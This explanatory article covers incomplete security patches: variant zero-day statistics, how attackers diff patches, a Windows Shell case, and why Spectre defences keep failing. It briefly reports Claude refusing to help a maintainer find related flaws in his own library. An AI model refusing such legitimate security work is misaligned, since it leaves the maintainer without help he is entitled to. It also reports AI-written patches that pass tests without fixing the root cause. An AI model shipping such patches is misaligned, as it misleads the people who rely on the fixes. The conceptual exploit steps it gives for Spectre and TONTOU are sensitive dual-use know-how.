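| Stone, 2020 | 24 detected zero-days | close relatives of publicly known flaws | 25% |
| Zero Day Initiative, 2022 | bugs it bought | results of faulty or incomplete patches | 10–20% |
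| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs | fixes that needed completing, usually more than a day later | about 7% |
| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 patches | patches with a later, unrecorded security supplement | 3% |
| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 CVEs | first fixes that a later listed patch completed | 2.6% |

Most of the spread comes from the second column. As an invented example of how far apart the percentages can be, suppose developers fix 10,000 vulnerabilities in a year and 3% of the fixes are incomplete, which leaves 300 flaws open. Attackers use 40 zero-days that year, and 16 of them come from those 300. Then 40% of exploited zero-days are variants, even though 97% of the fixes worked and attackers didn't use 284 of the 300 flaws left open.

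The cases counted as variants differ too. A zero-day can be a variant even if nobody shipped a bad patch. Stone's 2020 list, for example, includes the Apple font flaw that resembled Microsoft's. Such cases raise the share of zero-days counted as variants but don't appear in any study of incomplete fixes. The software also differs. Stone's lists consist largely of flaws in browsers, phones and Windows, which well-funded attackers care about most, while the studies of fixes cover thousands of open-source projects that few attackers look at.

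The figures for zero-days are probably more useful for deciding how much effort to put into patches, since they describe flaws that attackers used. But they are based on at most 83 zero-days, and 18 of those appear in two of the counts.

### Worse patches, or more people checking?

In October 2026 Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security vendor Terra Security, published a count of security fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or open to a bypass. His team searched every published CVE record and every advisory reviewed by GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. Markovic reports that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later described this way had been low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026.

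Antipov (2026), in *Linux чинят, а дыр становится больше*, reports that about 0.2% of fixes from 2019 to 2025 drew such an advisory within 90 days, against 2.3% in 2026. That is an elevenfold rise, or at least ninefold allowing for rounding, so Terra probably based its eightfold figure on a slightly different comparison. Terra has a commercial interest here, since it sells services and advises customers to keep testing after they patch, but it published the smaller of the two multiples.

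The old rate of 0.2% represents very few cases. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports 1,560 reviewed advisories published in May 2026, more than five times the usual monthly number, which implies about 300 in a usual month. At that pace, 0.2% is roughly seven broken fixes a year, so a few diligent researchers could have changed the rate.

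The number of people or AI systems looking for flaws grew very quickly at about the same time. *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*, by the security vendor Pixee, puts private vulnerability reports at roughly 550 a week in January 2026 and more than 3,000 later. During 2025, the number of CVEs that GitHub published had grown by only 10 to 16% a quarter, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* (Kobie, 2026) dates the jump in broken fixes to the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced AI models for security work.

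More reports would not raise the share by themselves, because they add new fixes as well as broken ones. For the share to rise, either more fixes must be incomplete or people must catch more of the incomplete ones. Let q be the share of fixes that are incomplete, and d the chance that someone notices an incomplete fix and gets an advisory published within 90 days. Terra measured the product:

share reported broken = q × d

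Li and Paxson estimated q at 7%. With that value, a product of 0.2% means that d was about 3%, so outsiders missed nearly all the failed fixes, at least for the first three months. If patches were no worse in 2026, d must have risen to about 33%. That is a large jump, but believable if people began running AI tools on every important patch. If d had instead stayed at 3%, q would have had to reach 80%. If q had started at 3% and d had not changed, q would still have had to reach about 35%. Patches are unlikely to have become that much worse within a few months, so closer checking almost certainly explains much of the rise.

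Terra's other main result also suggests that checking matters. Fixes for flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities are later reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors. Yomtov thinks the likely reason is that more people study a patch when attackers are already using the flaw. Comparing fixes from the same vendor is a sensible way to hold engineering quality roughly constant. But vendors also hurry when a flaw is under attack, and hurried fixes may well be worse, so the extra attention may not explain the whole difference.

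There is also some evidence for worse patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests without addressing the root cause. Underhill (2026) reports in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that the patches failed to fully fix the flaw in more than half of the cases.

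Human developers make the same mistakes, as the JScript and Roundcube patches showed. The six vulnerabilities were also complex, and Mierczuk and colleagues counted a patch as a failure if it wrongly changed the program's behavior, even when it stopped the attack. Still, if developers shipped many such patches in 2026 without careful review, q will have risen. Antipov cautions that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the increase in failed fixes.

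How often fixes fail also depends on the type of flaw. Terra found that server-side request forgery was 4.6 times as common among broken fixes as among all CVEs, and that prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes the properties of a JavaScript program's objects, was 11 times as common. Developers often repair both with a blocklist, which is a list of forbidden inputs. Woo and colleagues found that only five of 1,034 patches for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in someone else's web page, needed a supplement. The well-known remedy for cross-site scripting is to convert special characters so that the browser displays them instead of running them. Broken fixes would therefore increase in a year when researchers reported more flaws of the types that developers usually fix with blocklists, even if every developer worked exactly as before.

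Liu and colleagues found the opposite trend in the Linux kernel. Their cases become rarer from 2010 on, apart from a rebound around 2016, and they take this as a sign of more careful patching. The evidence for that is weak. They have fewer than two cases a year on average, and they don't adjust for the number of fixes. They also stopped collecting cases in August 2022, so recent mistakes had less time to be discovered. One of their cases took 1,564 days to be discovered, and a mistake from 2019 or later that took as long could not have been in the data. The same cut-off helps explain why they found the gap between first and second fix getting shorter.

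In Terra's newer data on the kernel, 3.2% of the vulnerabilities recorded as of 8 October 2026 had arisen in code that developers added to fix another vulnerability. The share was about 10% in two heavily edited parts of the kernel, which handle Windows-style file sharing and the scheduling of network traffic. Neither figure measures the proportion of kernel fixes that fail, so they can't show whether the decline that Liu and colleagues describe has continued or reversed.

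A better test would use old patches, for example by counting how many of the fixes that developers shipped in 2023 were first reported as broken in 2026. The quality of those patches was set in 2023, so a surge of reports about them could only come from closer checking. Terra's 90-day window excludes patches that old. There should be plenty of broken fixes to find, since Woo and colleagues identified 302 pieces of incompletely patched code in the latest versions of 95 popular open-source projects.

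## How do attackers get from a patch to a variant?

Attackers find variants by comparing the program before and after a patch. The comparison shows where the flaw was and what the vendor thought was wrong. If the patch is narrow, attackers can often reuse most of an existing exploit, so a variant takes much less work than a new flaw. AI systems have made patches even easier to read, which has intensified an old dispute over how much vendors should reveal when they fix something.

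### What a patch gives away

Open-source developers publish the lines of code they changed, usually with a note explaining them. Makers of closed software such as Windows ship only machine code, but researchers have tools that match the functions in the old and new versions and list the few that differ. The internet infrastructure company Akamai uses a system of AI agents called PatchDiff-AI for this. *Inside the Fix* (Dahan, 2026) describes how PatchDiff-AI traced a flaw that Microsoft patched in February 2026 to a single function, which didn't check the addresses of links strictly enough.

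The earlier example patch, which rejects pictures above a certain size, shows anyone who reads it which routine was at fault and that size was the problem. An attacker would naturally check next whether the patch handles negative sizes and whether any other routine copies pictures. According to Markovic, Oren Yomtov of Terra Security argues that a patch which blocks only the reported input exposes both the vulnerable code and the defender's idea of what the bug was. If that idea was too narrow, the attacker can look for what it left out.

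People who mean no harm also find flaws this way. PentesterLab's founder comes across bypasses while reading patches to prepare lessons. In *Every CVE Unlocks Another One*, the security blogger shmulc reports finding two new flaws in the download manager pyLoad after reading about ten earlier ones.

A description of one flaw is sometimes enough to help someone find more. In 2022, Jann Horn of Project Zero heard about a flaw that attackers had used in the driver for ARM's Mali graphics chips. He began reading the driver's code and found five more exploitable flaws in three weeks. His colleague Ian Beer, who tells the story, doesn't claim that these five shared a root cause with the first, so the description may only have led Horn to weak code. Several sources told Beer that Project Zero's finds matched flaws already for sale to attackers.

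A published patch, even a complete one, also helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. ARM fixed Horn's five flaws within weeks, but Project Zero later found that all its Mali test devices were still vulnerable because the phone makers had not passed on the fixes. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told Assured (2024) that releasing a patch raises the risk, because attackers use it to build an exploit before most companies have installed the patch. If the patch is incomplete, people who installed it are at risk too.

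### What a variant costs

Stone wants complete fixes so that attackers have to start from scratch by finding a new vulnerability, learning an unfamiliar part of the software, and developing a new exploitation method. The attacker behind the JScript series avoided most of this by using the same exploitation method four times, which Stone says gave the work a "plug and play" quality.

The table below uses invented numbers, in days of skilled work, for an attacker whose exploit a vendor has just discovered. In each row, the attacker takes whichever route back to a working exploit requires the least work.

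| Vendor's response | Finding a flaw | Learning the component | Building a method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow fix | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Narrow fix, plus a mitigation that defeats the old method | 5 | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| Complete fix | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Removal of the whole component | 60 | 20 | 40 | 120 |

After a patch, an attacker can build a variant of the old exploit or look for a new flaw, and will choose whichever takes less time. A narrow fix delays the attacker only by the time it takes to change the exploit, which is five days in this example. Making new flaws ten times harder to find wouldn't lengthen that delay, because the attacker doesn't need a new flaw. Four exploits in a row take 135 days if the vendor answers each with a narrow fix (120 for the first and 5 for each of the others), and 300 days if every fix is complete. Even a complete fix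 doesn't quite force the attacker to start from scratch, since the old method may work on an unrelated flaw in the same component.

In practice the attacker doesn't know beforehand whether a patch is incomplete. Let p be the chance that it is, c the cost of studying it, and a the cost of adapting the old exploit to any gap. Studying the patch first costs c + pa + (1 − p)n on average, and going straight for a new flaw costs n. Studying it first is therefore cheaper when

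c < p(n − a).

With c at 3 days, a at 2 and n at 60, an attacker should study any patch that has more than about a 5% chance of being incomplete. Li and Paxson estimated that 7% of open-source fixes were incomplete. If c fell to an hour and nothing else changed, the threshold would drop to about 0.2%, and nearly every patch would be worth reading. But if the time needed to find new flaws and adapt old exploits fell by the same proportion, the threshold would stay at about 5%.

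Beer thinks real attackers reason much like this. He expects them to try reviving known flaws before looking for new ones, as long as vendors skip thorough root-cause analysis. The model doesn't account for the chance that defenders who have seen the original attack will recognise a variant sooner.

### The Windows Shell case

In December 2025, APT28 (Fancy Bear), a Russian state hacking group, attacked targets in Ukraine and several EU countries with a malicious Windows shortcut. The shortcut exploited both the link-checking flaw that PatchDiff-AI traced and CVE-2026-21510, a flaw in Windows Shell, the part of Windows that displays folders and opens files.

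Dahan (2026), in *A Shortcut to Coercion*, explains the second flaw. The shortcut pointed to a Control Panel item on the attacker's server, and Windows ran the item's code without using SmartScreen, which checks a file's signature and origin. Windows could already request this check when it opened files, but the code path for Control Panel items never did.

Microsoft's February 2026 patch made that route request the check, and SmartScreen then blocked the attacker's code. But when Akamai's researchers tested the patch, the victim's computer was still logging in to the attacker's server. The new check came late in a sequence that had begun much earlier:

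```
when the user opens the folder that holds the shortcut:
    contact the server it points to, to look for an icon
    log in to that server automatically
when Windows is about to run the item:
    check its signature and origin        (added in February)
    run it only if it passes
```

The automatic login sends a value computed from the user's password. An attacker can try to work out the password from it, or relay the login to another machine and pose as the user. The victim only has to open the folder containing the shortcut.

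Whether the February patch fully fixed the flaw depends on how the flaw is defined. The patch stopped Windows from running unchecked code, but only partly stopped it from trusting any server named in a stranger's shortcut. The remaining flaw was less dangerous, with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for the original (The Hacker News, 2026).

Akamai withheld the details while the gap was open. Microsoft fixed it on 14 April as CVE-2026-32202, without marking it as exploited. On 27 April the company corrected its advisory to say that attackers were using the flaw. *CVE-2026-32202* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day and gave federal agencies until 12 May to act. Help Net Security's *CISA, Microsoft warn of active exploitation of Windows Shell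 vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026) points out that security teams had no formal signal before these warnings that the April patch was urgent. According to Markovic, the advisory doesn't mention the earlier CVE, so readers had little reason to connect the new one with APT28.

Microsoft has not said who exploited the remaining flaw, or how. The attackers may not have needed to study the February patch to find the gap. Akamai's test suggests that the December shortcut, unchanged, would still have made a patched computer log in to the attacker's server. In that case, the February patch stopped attackers from running code, but they could still steal logins with the same shortcut.

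The April fix was also incomplete. It was meant to allow the icon lookup only for shortcuts stored in trusted locations. 0patch's *Broken official patches for Windows Shell Spoofing Vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026) reports that this works on the newest versions of Windows, but that an attacker could bypass the check on several other versions Microsoft still supported, including Windows 10 22H2 and Windows Server 2022, even with the June updates installed. 0patch sells unofficial patches, so it profits when official ones are broken, but it names the affected versions, has a working proof of concept, and reported the problem to Microsoft.

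### What AI has changed

Anil Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a path traversal flaw, which lets an outsider request files from folders that should be off limits. The reporter had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) says that Claude refused to look for related problems, but that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several. His agent also wrote a working exploit for a test server in under a minute.

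He then opened the fix to public review, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, someone was probing his website with the same kind of request. He concludes that automated systems are watching public code for fixes. That is plausible, but scanners constantly send requests of this kind to web servers, so some of the probes may have been coincidental.

He also found that his agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it involved. PentesterLab (2026) describes two similar cases from July. Researchers had mentioned flaws in Fastjson, a Java library, and in the website software WordPress, and other people built working exploits before the full write-ups appeared. A hint seems to help an AI system a great deal. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their public descriptions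 and 7% without them. In the cost model, c had fallen much further than n. Models have since become far better at finding flaws unaided, so the difference may well be smaller now.

The fall in the mean time from patch to exploit doesn't show by itself that attackers are reading patches faster, because the mean includes zero-days, which are exploited before a patch exists. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean at an estimated −7 days. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If attackers exploited half of all flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the mean would be −7, even though nobody had turned a patch into an exploit in less than 16 days.

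In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the security company VulnCheck reports that the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Together, these figures are consistent with attackers getting faster after disclosure, as would happen if reading patches took less effort. But the number of new CVEs also jumped in 2026, and with more recent flaws to choose from, the exploited ones would be younger on average even if attackers worked no faster.

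Individual cases can be much quicker than the median. Madhavapeddy lists a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, that someone tried to exploit nine hours after the advisory, although no proof of concept was public. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the gap was 20 hours.

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity is more optimistic about AI, telling Infosecurity Magazine that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%. This low rate is reassuring about AI-discovered flaws, but it has little bearing on patches, because an attacker can use AI to exploit a flaw that a human found.

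### Quiet fixes and public ones

Developers have long disagreed about whether to announce that a change fixes a security flaw. For years, the Linux kernel developers were the best known for not announcing it. According to PentesterLab, they shipped small changes with innocuous descriptions and no CVE, on the official view that a security fix is just another fix. The descriptions therefore didn't show attackers which changes fixed security flaws. Other maintainers have hidden fixes among renamed variables and reformatted code to slow down anyone comparing versions.

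When a fix is released quietly, users don't know they need to hurry. The wrong label on Microsoft's April patch had that effect for thirteen days. Delays are common in open source too. The security company Endor Labs found that 69% of advisories came out after the patch, with a median delay of 25 days, according to BetaNews' *Want a 75 percent chance of breaking your app?*. During that time, anyone who reads the code can find the clue to the flaw, but users who rely on advisories haven't been told about it.

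AI weakens the case for quiet fixes. PentesterLab's founder argues that padding a patch worked because people gave up on reading thousands of changed lines, and that language models make this much reading practical. He suggests that maintainers may instead need to disguise security fixes as optimisations or routine clean-ups. That could mislead a model for a while, but it would also mislead the project's own developers. WebKit's developers explained their 2013 fix openly, and later colleagues still removed part of it because it looked unnecessary. A fix disguised as an optimisation would be even easier to remove by mistake.

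Public detail also lets outsiders check the vendor's work. 0patch used Dahan's published analysis to reproduce the Windows flaw, which is how it discovered that the April fix failed on older versions.

Madhavapeddy goes further and argues that embargoes, in which maintainers keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, no longer give them extra time. His own case supports a narrower claim, because the probes he noticed came after he had made the fix public, and the secrecy before that may well have held. The dangerous period was between publishing the fix and getting it to users. Google shortens this period for Chrome by prioritizing delivering fixes to users over adding them to the public code. Madhavapeddy points out that OCaml's developers can't do this because they don't control the computers that run their software.

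Some projects let that period continue indefinitely. Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca looks for fixes that maintainers have added to a project's main code but not to its latest release. He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that his automated search had found thousands. The notes attached to these changes often cite the security advisory by number, which helps attackers identify the flaw while users still have no fixed release to install.

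Maintainers can reduce what a patch reveals without hiding anything. PentesterLab's founder suggests removing the capability an exploit relies on, because a narrow fix reveals the flaw more precisely. If the broader change also repairs the root cause, an attacker who works out its purpose can still exploit the old flaw on unpatched computers, but has no variant to use on patched ones.

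## Why do Spectre attacks keep returning?

Spectre attacks keep returning because they exploit prediction, which makes processors so much faster that nobody wants to give it up. Since January 2018, chipmakers and operating-system developers have blocked one way of abusing it after another. Each defence relied on an assumption about how the predictors behave, and researchers have repeatedly found one of these assumptions to be false, as recently as August 2026. Meltdown, a related flaw disclosed at the same time, had a narrower cause that chipmakers could correct in new chips.

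### Working ahead on a prediction

A processor can carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. Programs contain many branches, which are points where the next instruction depends on some value. If that value hasn't arrived from memory yet, a circuit called the branch predictor uses the outcomes of earlier branches to predict which path the program will take, and the processor continues along that path instead of waiting. This is called speculative execution. The processor keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise it discards them and takes the other path.

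Discarding the results restores everything the program can normally see, but it doesn't restore the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Anything the processor fetched on the wrong path stays there. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen compare this to a hiker who takes a wrong turn and walks back, leaving footprints in the mud. A program can't list what is in the cache, but it can tell whether data is there by timing its own reads, because cached data arrives sooner.

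A side channel is a by-product of a computation, such as its timing, sound or power use, that reveals information about the data. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) traces the idea to the 1950s. In 1956 British intelligence bugged a telephone next to a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London and worked out the machine's daily settings from its clicks. By the mid-2000s, researchers could extract whole encryption keys by timing the cache. In one common method, the attacker removes some shared data from the cache, lets the victim's program run, then times a read of that data, which is fast if the program has used it.

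Those older attacks could only reveal what the victim's program did anyway. With Spectre, the attacker makes the processor do something while running the victim's program that the program would never do, then reads the traces. The engineers who developed speculative execution between the 1960s and the 1980s judged it by its speed. Randal doesn't blame them, because nobody had yet thought of attacks on the cache.

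### Variant 1: a check the processor doesn't wait for

The first form of Spectre exploits a bounds check, which is the ordinary test that keeps a program from reading past the end of a list. Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of software defences, give an example much like this one:

```
if i < length of A:
    x = A[i]
    y = B[x]
```

Suppose A has 16 entries, the attacker can choose i, and a secret byte with the value 83 is stored in memory where A[1000] would be if A were that long. The attack takes five steps.

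1. The attacker runs the code many times with values of i below 16, so the predictor comes to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker gets the length of A and all of B out of the cache, then runs the code with i = 1000.
3. While the length is on its way from memory, the processor predicts that the check will pass. It reads the secret, 83, and then reads B[83], which brings that entry into the cache.
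4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards x and y, and the program carries on correctly.
5. The attacker times a read of each entry in B. Only B[83] is fast, so the secret is 83.

This works only if the entries of B are far enough apart that the processor doesn't fetch two of them together. The attacker can read the victim's memory one byte at a time by repeating the steps with other values of i.

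The FreeType developers had put their check one line too late, and moving it fixed the flaw. In this program, the check is already in the right place and tests the right thing, so there is no bug in the usual sense. Developers can add a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait until the check is finished, but they have to add one wherever such code occurs. One of the first tools to add fences automatically, in Microsoft's compiler, looked for known patterns of vulnerable code. According to Cauligi and colleagues, it missed similar code that was just as vulnerable, much as a blocklist would.

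### Variant 2 and Meltdown

Variant 2 exploits indirect branches, where the program looks up the address to jump to while it is running. Randal points out that an ordinary branch has only two possible destinations, while an indirect one can lead anywhere. The predictor stores the destinations of earlier jumps, and an attacker can train it so that an indirect branch in the kernel, the core of the operating system, speculatively jumps to an address the attacker chooses. The attacker picks the address of a disclosure gadget, a piece of existing kernel code that happens to read memory and leave a trace in the cache. Because the kernel can read all of the machine's memory, the attacker can use the gadget to read it too.

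Processors also predict where a function will return to. They do this with the return stack buffer, a short list of the places that called the most recent functions. Attackers can tamper with this list too, which caused several variant 2 defences to fail.

In a Meltdown attack, a program tries to read kernel memory without permission. The attack doesn't depend on a wrong prediction. *PerSpectron* (2026) explains that affected processors acted on the permission check only when the instruction was about to become final. By then, later instructions could have used the forbidden data and left a trace of it in the cache.

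### Five defences and what broke them

| Defence against variant 2 | Assumption | Attack that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | The processor predicts returns only from the return stack buffer | Retbleed, 2022 |
| eIBRS | Keeping the kernel's stored destinations separate is enough | Branch History Injection, 2022, and a successor in 2024 |
| IBPB | The barrier erases every stored indirect prediction | ETH Zurich's attack, 2024 |
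| Isolation between privilege levels | Attackers can train the predictor only with their own code | Training Solo, 2025 |
| Clearing the predictor before use | Nothing can tamper with it between clearing and use | TONTOU, 2026 |

Retpoline was the first widely used defence. It replaces each indirect jump in the kernel with code that puts a harmless address at the top of the return stack buffer and then runs a return instruction. Trujillo and Yan describe in *TONTOU* how Retbleed got around it. On Intel chips, an attacker could empty the buffer, and the processor then predicted returns from the store of jump destinations that retpoline was meant to avoid. On AMD chips, an attacker could steer returns through that store directly.

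AMD responded by sending every kernel return through one central return instruction and clearing the prediction for it whenever the processor entered the kernel. In 2023, an attack called Inception bypassed this defence. AMD's predictor can predict a function call at an address that holds some other instruction, and it updates the return stack buffer before the processor identifies the actual instruction. An attacker could therefore fill the buffer after the kernel had cleared the prediction. AMD's next defence, Safe RET, puts a harmless address on the buffer immediately before every return.

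Intel had moved the separation between programs and the kernel into hardware with eIBRS, which stops branch destinations trained by an ordinary program from affecting the kernel. But the predictor also uses the history of recent branches to choose among stored destinations, and that history carried over from the program into the kernel. In Branch History Injection, the attacker can set up a history that makes the predictor choose a destination the kernel had stored for a different branch.

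The 2022 demonstration used eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel, so Linux developers relied on denying ordinary users access to it. That stopped the demonstration but left the shared branch history in place. In 2024, a successor called InSpectre Gadget carried out the same attack using only code already in the kernel. Intel then recommended clearing the history on every entry to the kernel, or isolating it in hardware on newer chips.

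The IBPB barrier is supposed to erase all indirect predictions when the machine switches between programs or virtual machines. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found that faulty microcode, a processor's updatable low-level software, kept some return predictions on recent Intel chips. Slashdot's *Spectre Flaws Still Haunt Intel, AMD as Researchers Found Fresh Attack Method* lists the 12th to 14th generations of Intel Core among those affected, and reports that Wikner and his ETH Zurich colleague Kaveh Razavi also leaked kernel memory on AMD chips. Intel fixed its barrier with a microcode update. Of the five cases, this one is the closest to an ordinary software bug, because the barrier's design was sound but Intel implemented it incorrectly.

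*Training Solo*, by Wiebing and Giuffrida of the VUSec group in Amsterdam, is more troubling because its attack works even if isolation between ordinary programs and the kernel is perfect. The attacker gets the kernel to train its own predictor. Linux lets any user install small filters that the kernel runs, for example to restrict which system calls a program may make. The jumps in such a filter become part of the kernel's own branch history. By choosing those jumps, an attacker can give two kernel branches matching histories, so the predictor confuses them. On Intel's latest chips at the time, the method leaked 1.7 kilobytes a second.

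Wiebing and Giuffrida also found two hardware flaws that let direct jumps, whose destination never changes, train predictions for indirect ones. They used one of the flaws to leak kernel memory at 17 kilobytes a second on somewhat older Intel chips. Intel responded with microcode updates and a new instruction that stops old branch history from influencing later predictions. VUSec's *Training Solo* mentions that Google researchers have since described kernel code that might set up matching histories without any filter. Branch History Injection had developed similarly, with an early demonstration that needed a special facility and a later one that didn't.

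Also in May 2025, ETH Zurich researchers published Branch Privilege Injection, which gets past eIBRS because Intel's predictor records training with a delay. AMD's *Privilege Desynchronization* (2025) says AMD's processors are unaffected.

### TONTOU: an interrupt at the wrong moment

By 2026 most variant 2 defences worked by clearing or isolating the predictor before the kernel used it. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT noticed that clearing and use are two separate events, so there is always a gap between them. They named the resulting class of attacks TONTOU, for time of neutralization to time of use. In Safe RET the gap is only two instructions, or six bytes, long:

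```
whenever a kernel function finishes:
    put a harmless address on the return stack buffer
    (gap: two instructions, including the return itself)
    the return uses the address on top of the buffer
```

The researchers exploited the gap with an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its work and run a short routine called a handler. Linux lets any program set a timer that triggers an interrupt at a time specified to the nanosecond. If the interrupt arrives in the gap, the handler runs after the clearing and before the return. The attacker has already used Inception to prepare the predictor, so running the handler refills the return stack buffer with the attacker's address. When the handler finishes, the return uses that address, so Inception works again despite Safe RET, the patch designed to stop it.

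The gap normally lasts only tens of nanoseconds, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. To widen it, the researchers used a second program on the same processor core to keep pushing the six bytes out of the cache, so the processor had to wait for them. They also tried many system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) and chose the one for writing data. Interrupts landed in its gap 5 to 12% of the time, and in about 2% of cases the attacker also controlled two of the values the gadget would use.

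The full attack ran on an AMD Zen 2 desktop processor with 16 GB of memory and Linux 6.14, with all default defences on. Linux places the kernel at a random location in memory, which the attack found in all ten attempts, taking a median of about nine minutes. It then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with 91.97% accuracy. Copying all 16 GB at that rate would take about a century, so an attacker has to know where to look. The researchers used a quicker test to search for the file that holds Linux's password hashes, and found it in five of ten attempts. The search took 18 minutes on average.

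The evidence for other chips is weaker. On two Intel processors, interrupts caused wrong predictions in the kernel in 0.037% and 0.22% of attempts, despite Intel's defences. But the researchers had added their own code to the kernel and lengthened the gap for this test, and they did not steal any data on Intel. The basic attack never worked on AMD's Zen 4, although they think a modified version might.

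### How the vendors replied

Trujillo and Yan reported the attack to AMD and Intel in February 2026. AMD planned a kernel patch from the start, and two of its engineers wrote one, dated 2 June. If an interrupt arrives during Safe RET, the patched kernel adjusts its state as though the sequence had already finished, and so never executes the vulnerable return. This works for any interrupt, so the patch is broader than a fix for timer interrupts alone would have been. But it covers only Safe RET, and the researchers suspect that several older defences have a similar gap.

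Linux released the patch on 6 August (*ChangeLog 6.18.43*, 2026). The next morning, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman withdrew the first version from an older line of the kernel as "incorrect" and released a corrected version half an hour later (*ChangeLog 6.6.150*, 2026). TuxCare's *CVE-2026-68480* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 4.7 out of 10.

AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected and attributes the problem to Linux's implementation of Safe RET. This is accurate but incomplete. Safe RET is kernel code, but the kernel needs it only because of how AMD's predictor behaves. The Hacker News noted that the bulletin named no patch, kernel version or CVE, so administrators would have struggled to tell whether their machines had the fix.

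Intel decided that it didn't need to do anything new. Its *TONTOU* (2026) relates the behaviour to Branch History Injection and to attacks within a single privilege level, and says that existing guidance is sufficient and that Intel has seen no real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Intel paid the researchers a bonus but told them that practical exploitation "depends on many factors".

Intel is right that nobody has shown a complete attack on its chips. Its claim about the guidance is harder to accept, because the wrong predictions occurred with Intel's recommended defences in place, the history-clearing loop on one chip and hardware isolation on the other. The Hacker News read the guidance and found no mention of interrupts. Trujillo and Yan also warn that running the clearing loop again after each interrupt could make the problem worse on Intel chips, because their attack needs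 the branch history to be the same each time and the loop would ensure that it is. A newer Intel instruction should help on recent chips.

Arm, whose designs are in most phones, also considers its existing guidance adequate. AMD gave a similar answer the same month about an attack that builds on variant 1 by chaining small pieces of code. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) says the work describes no new vulnerability. If prediction itself is the root cause, the vendors have reason to call these attacks old problems, but guidance written for earlier attacks may still not cover the new ones.

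### Cloudflare's bet on detection

Browser makers concluded early on that they couldn't stop Spectre attacks between scripts that share a process (a running program with its own memory), so they moved different websites into separate processes. Cloudflare's Workers service, which runs customers' scripts on Cloudflare's servers, still puts thousands of customers in one process because a separate process for each would take too long to start.

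Cloudflare relied on making attacks slow and then catching them. Scripts can't read the precise clock they would need to time the cache. Dynamic Process Isolation detects scripts that cause suspiciously many wrong predictions and moves each into its own process. The best known attack leaked only 120 bits an hour, and a script could run for only 30 seconds at a time. *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation*, which introduced the system, described it as "fully mitigating cross-tenant Spectre attacks".

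Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, overcame each of these obstacles on Cloudflare's live servers, working with the company and attacking only their own scripts. They used messages to and from another machine as a clock. It was far too coarse to time a single read from the cache, so they repeated an access pattern that turned a tiny timing difference into a large one. Regular messages also reset the 30-second limit, so one script ran for more than 20 hours. The detector would have acted too late, because it moved a script only after it had finished. It also measured wrong predictions relative to another kind of processor activity, which the constant messages increased until the script looked normal.

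The attack leaked up to 12 bits a second with 99.16% accuracy, 360 times the earlier rate. Stealing a 200-character login token, or 1,600 bits, would take a little over two minutes, compared with more than 13 hours before. Cloudflare has since improved the detector and removed many of the memory addresses that the attack manipulated. In September 2025 it also began using a hardware feature that locks each script's memory with its own key. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that removing the addresses and locking memory with keys are both incomplete defences against Spectre, a more cautious position than the earlier claim.

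### When the root cause is a useful feature

With Meltdown, the processor could look up whether a program had permission to read the data, so chipmakers only had to make the processor withhold data from programs without permission. This barely affects correct programs, since they don't depend on data they aren't allowed to read. AMD's chips were never vulnerable to the first versions of Meltdown, according to Randal, which suggests that chips could be fast without the flaw. She also credits Arm with formally proving that some generations of its hardware are safe from Meltdown.

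In a Spectre attack, the processor can't yet check whether it predicted the right path, because that depends on a value that hasn't arrived. Waiting for the value would prevent the attack, but speculation exists to avoid that wait. Defences therefore leave prediction in place and block particular ways of abusing it.

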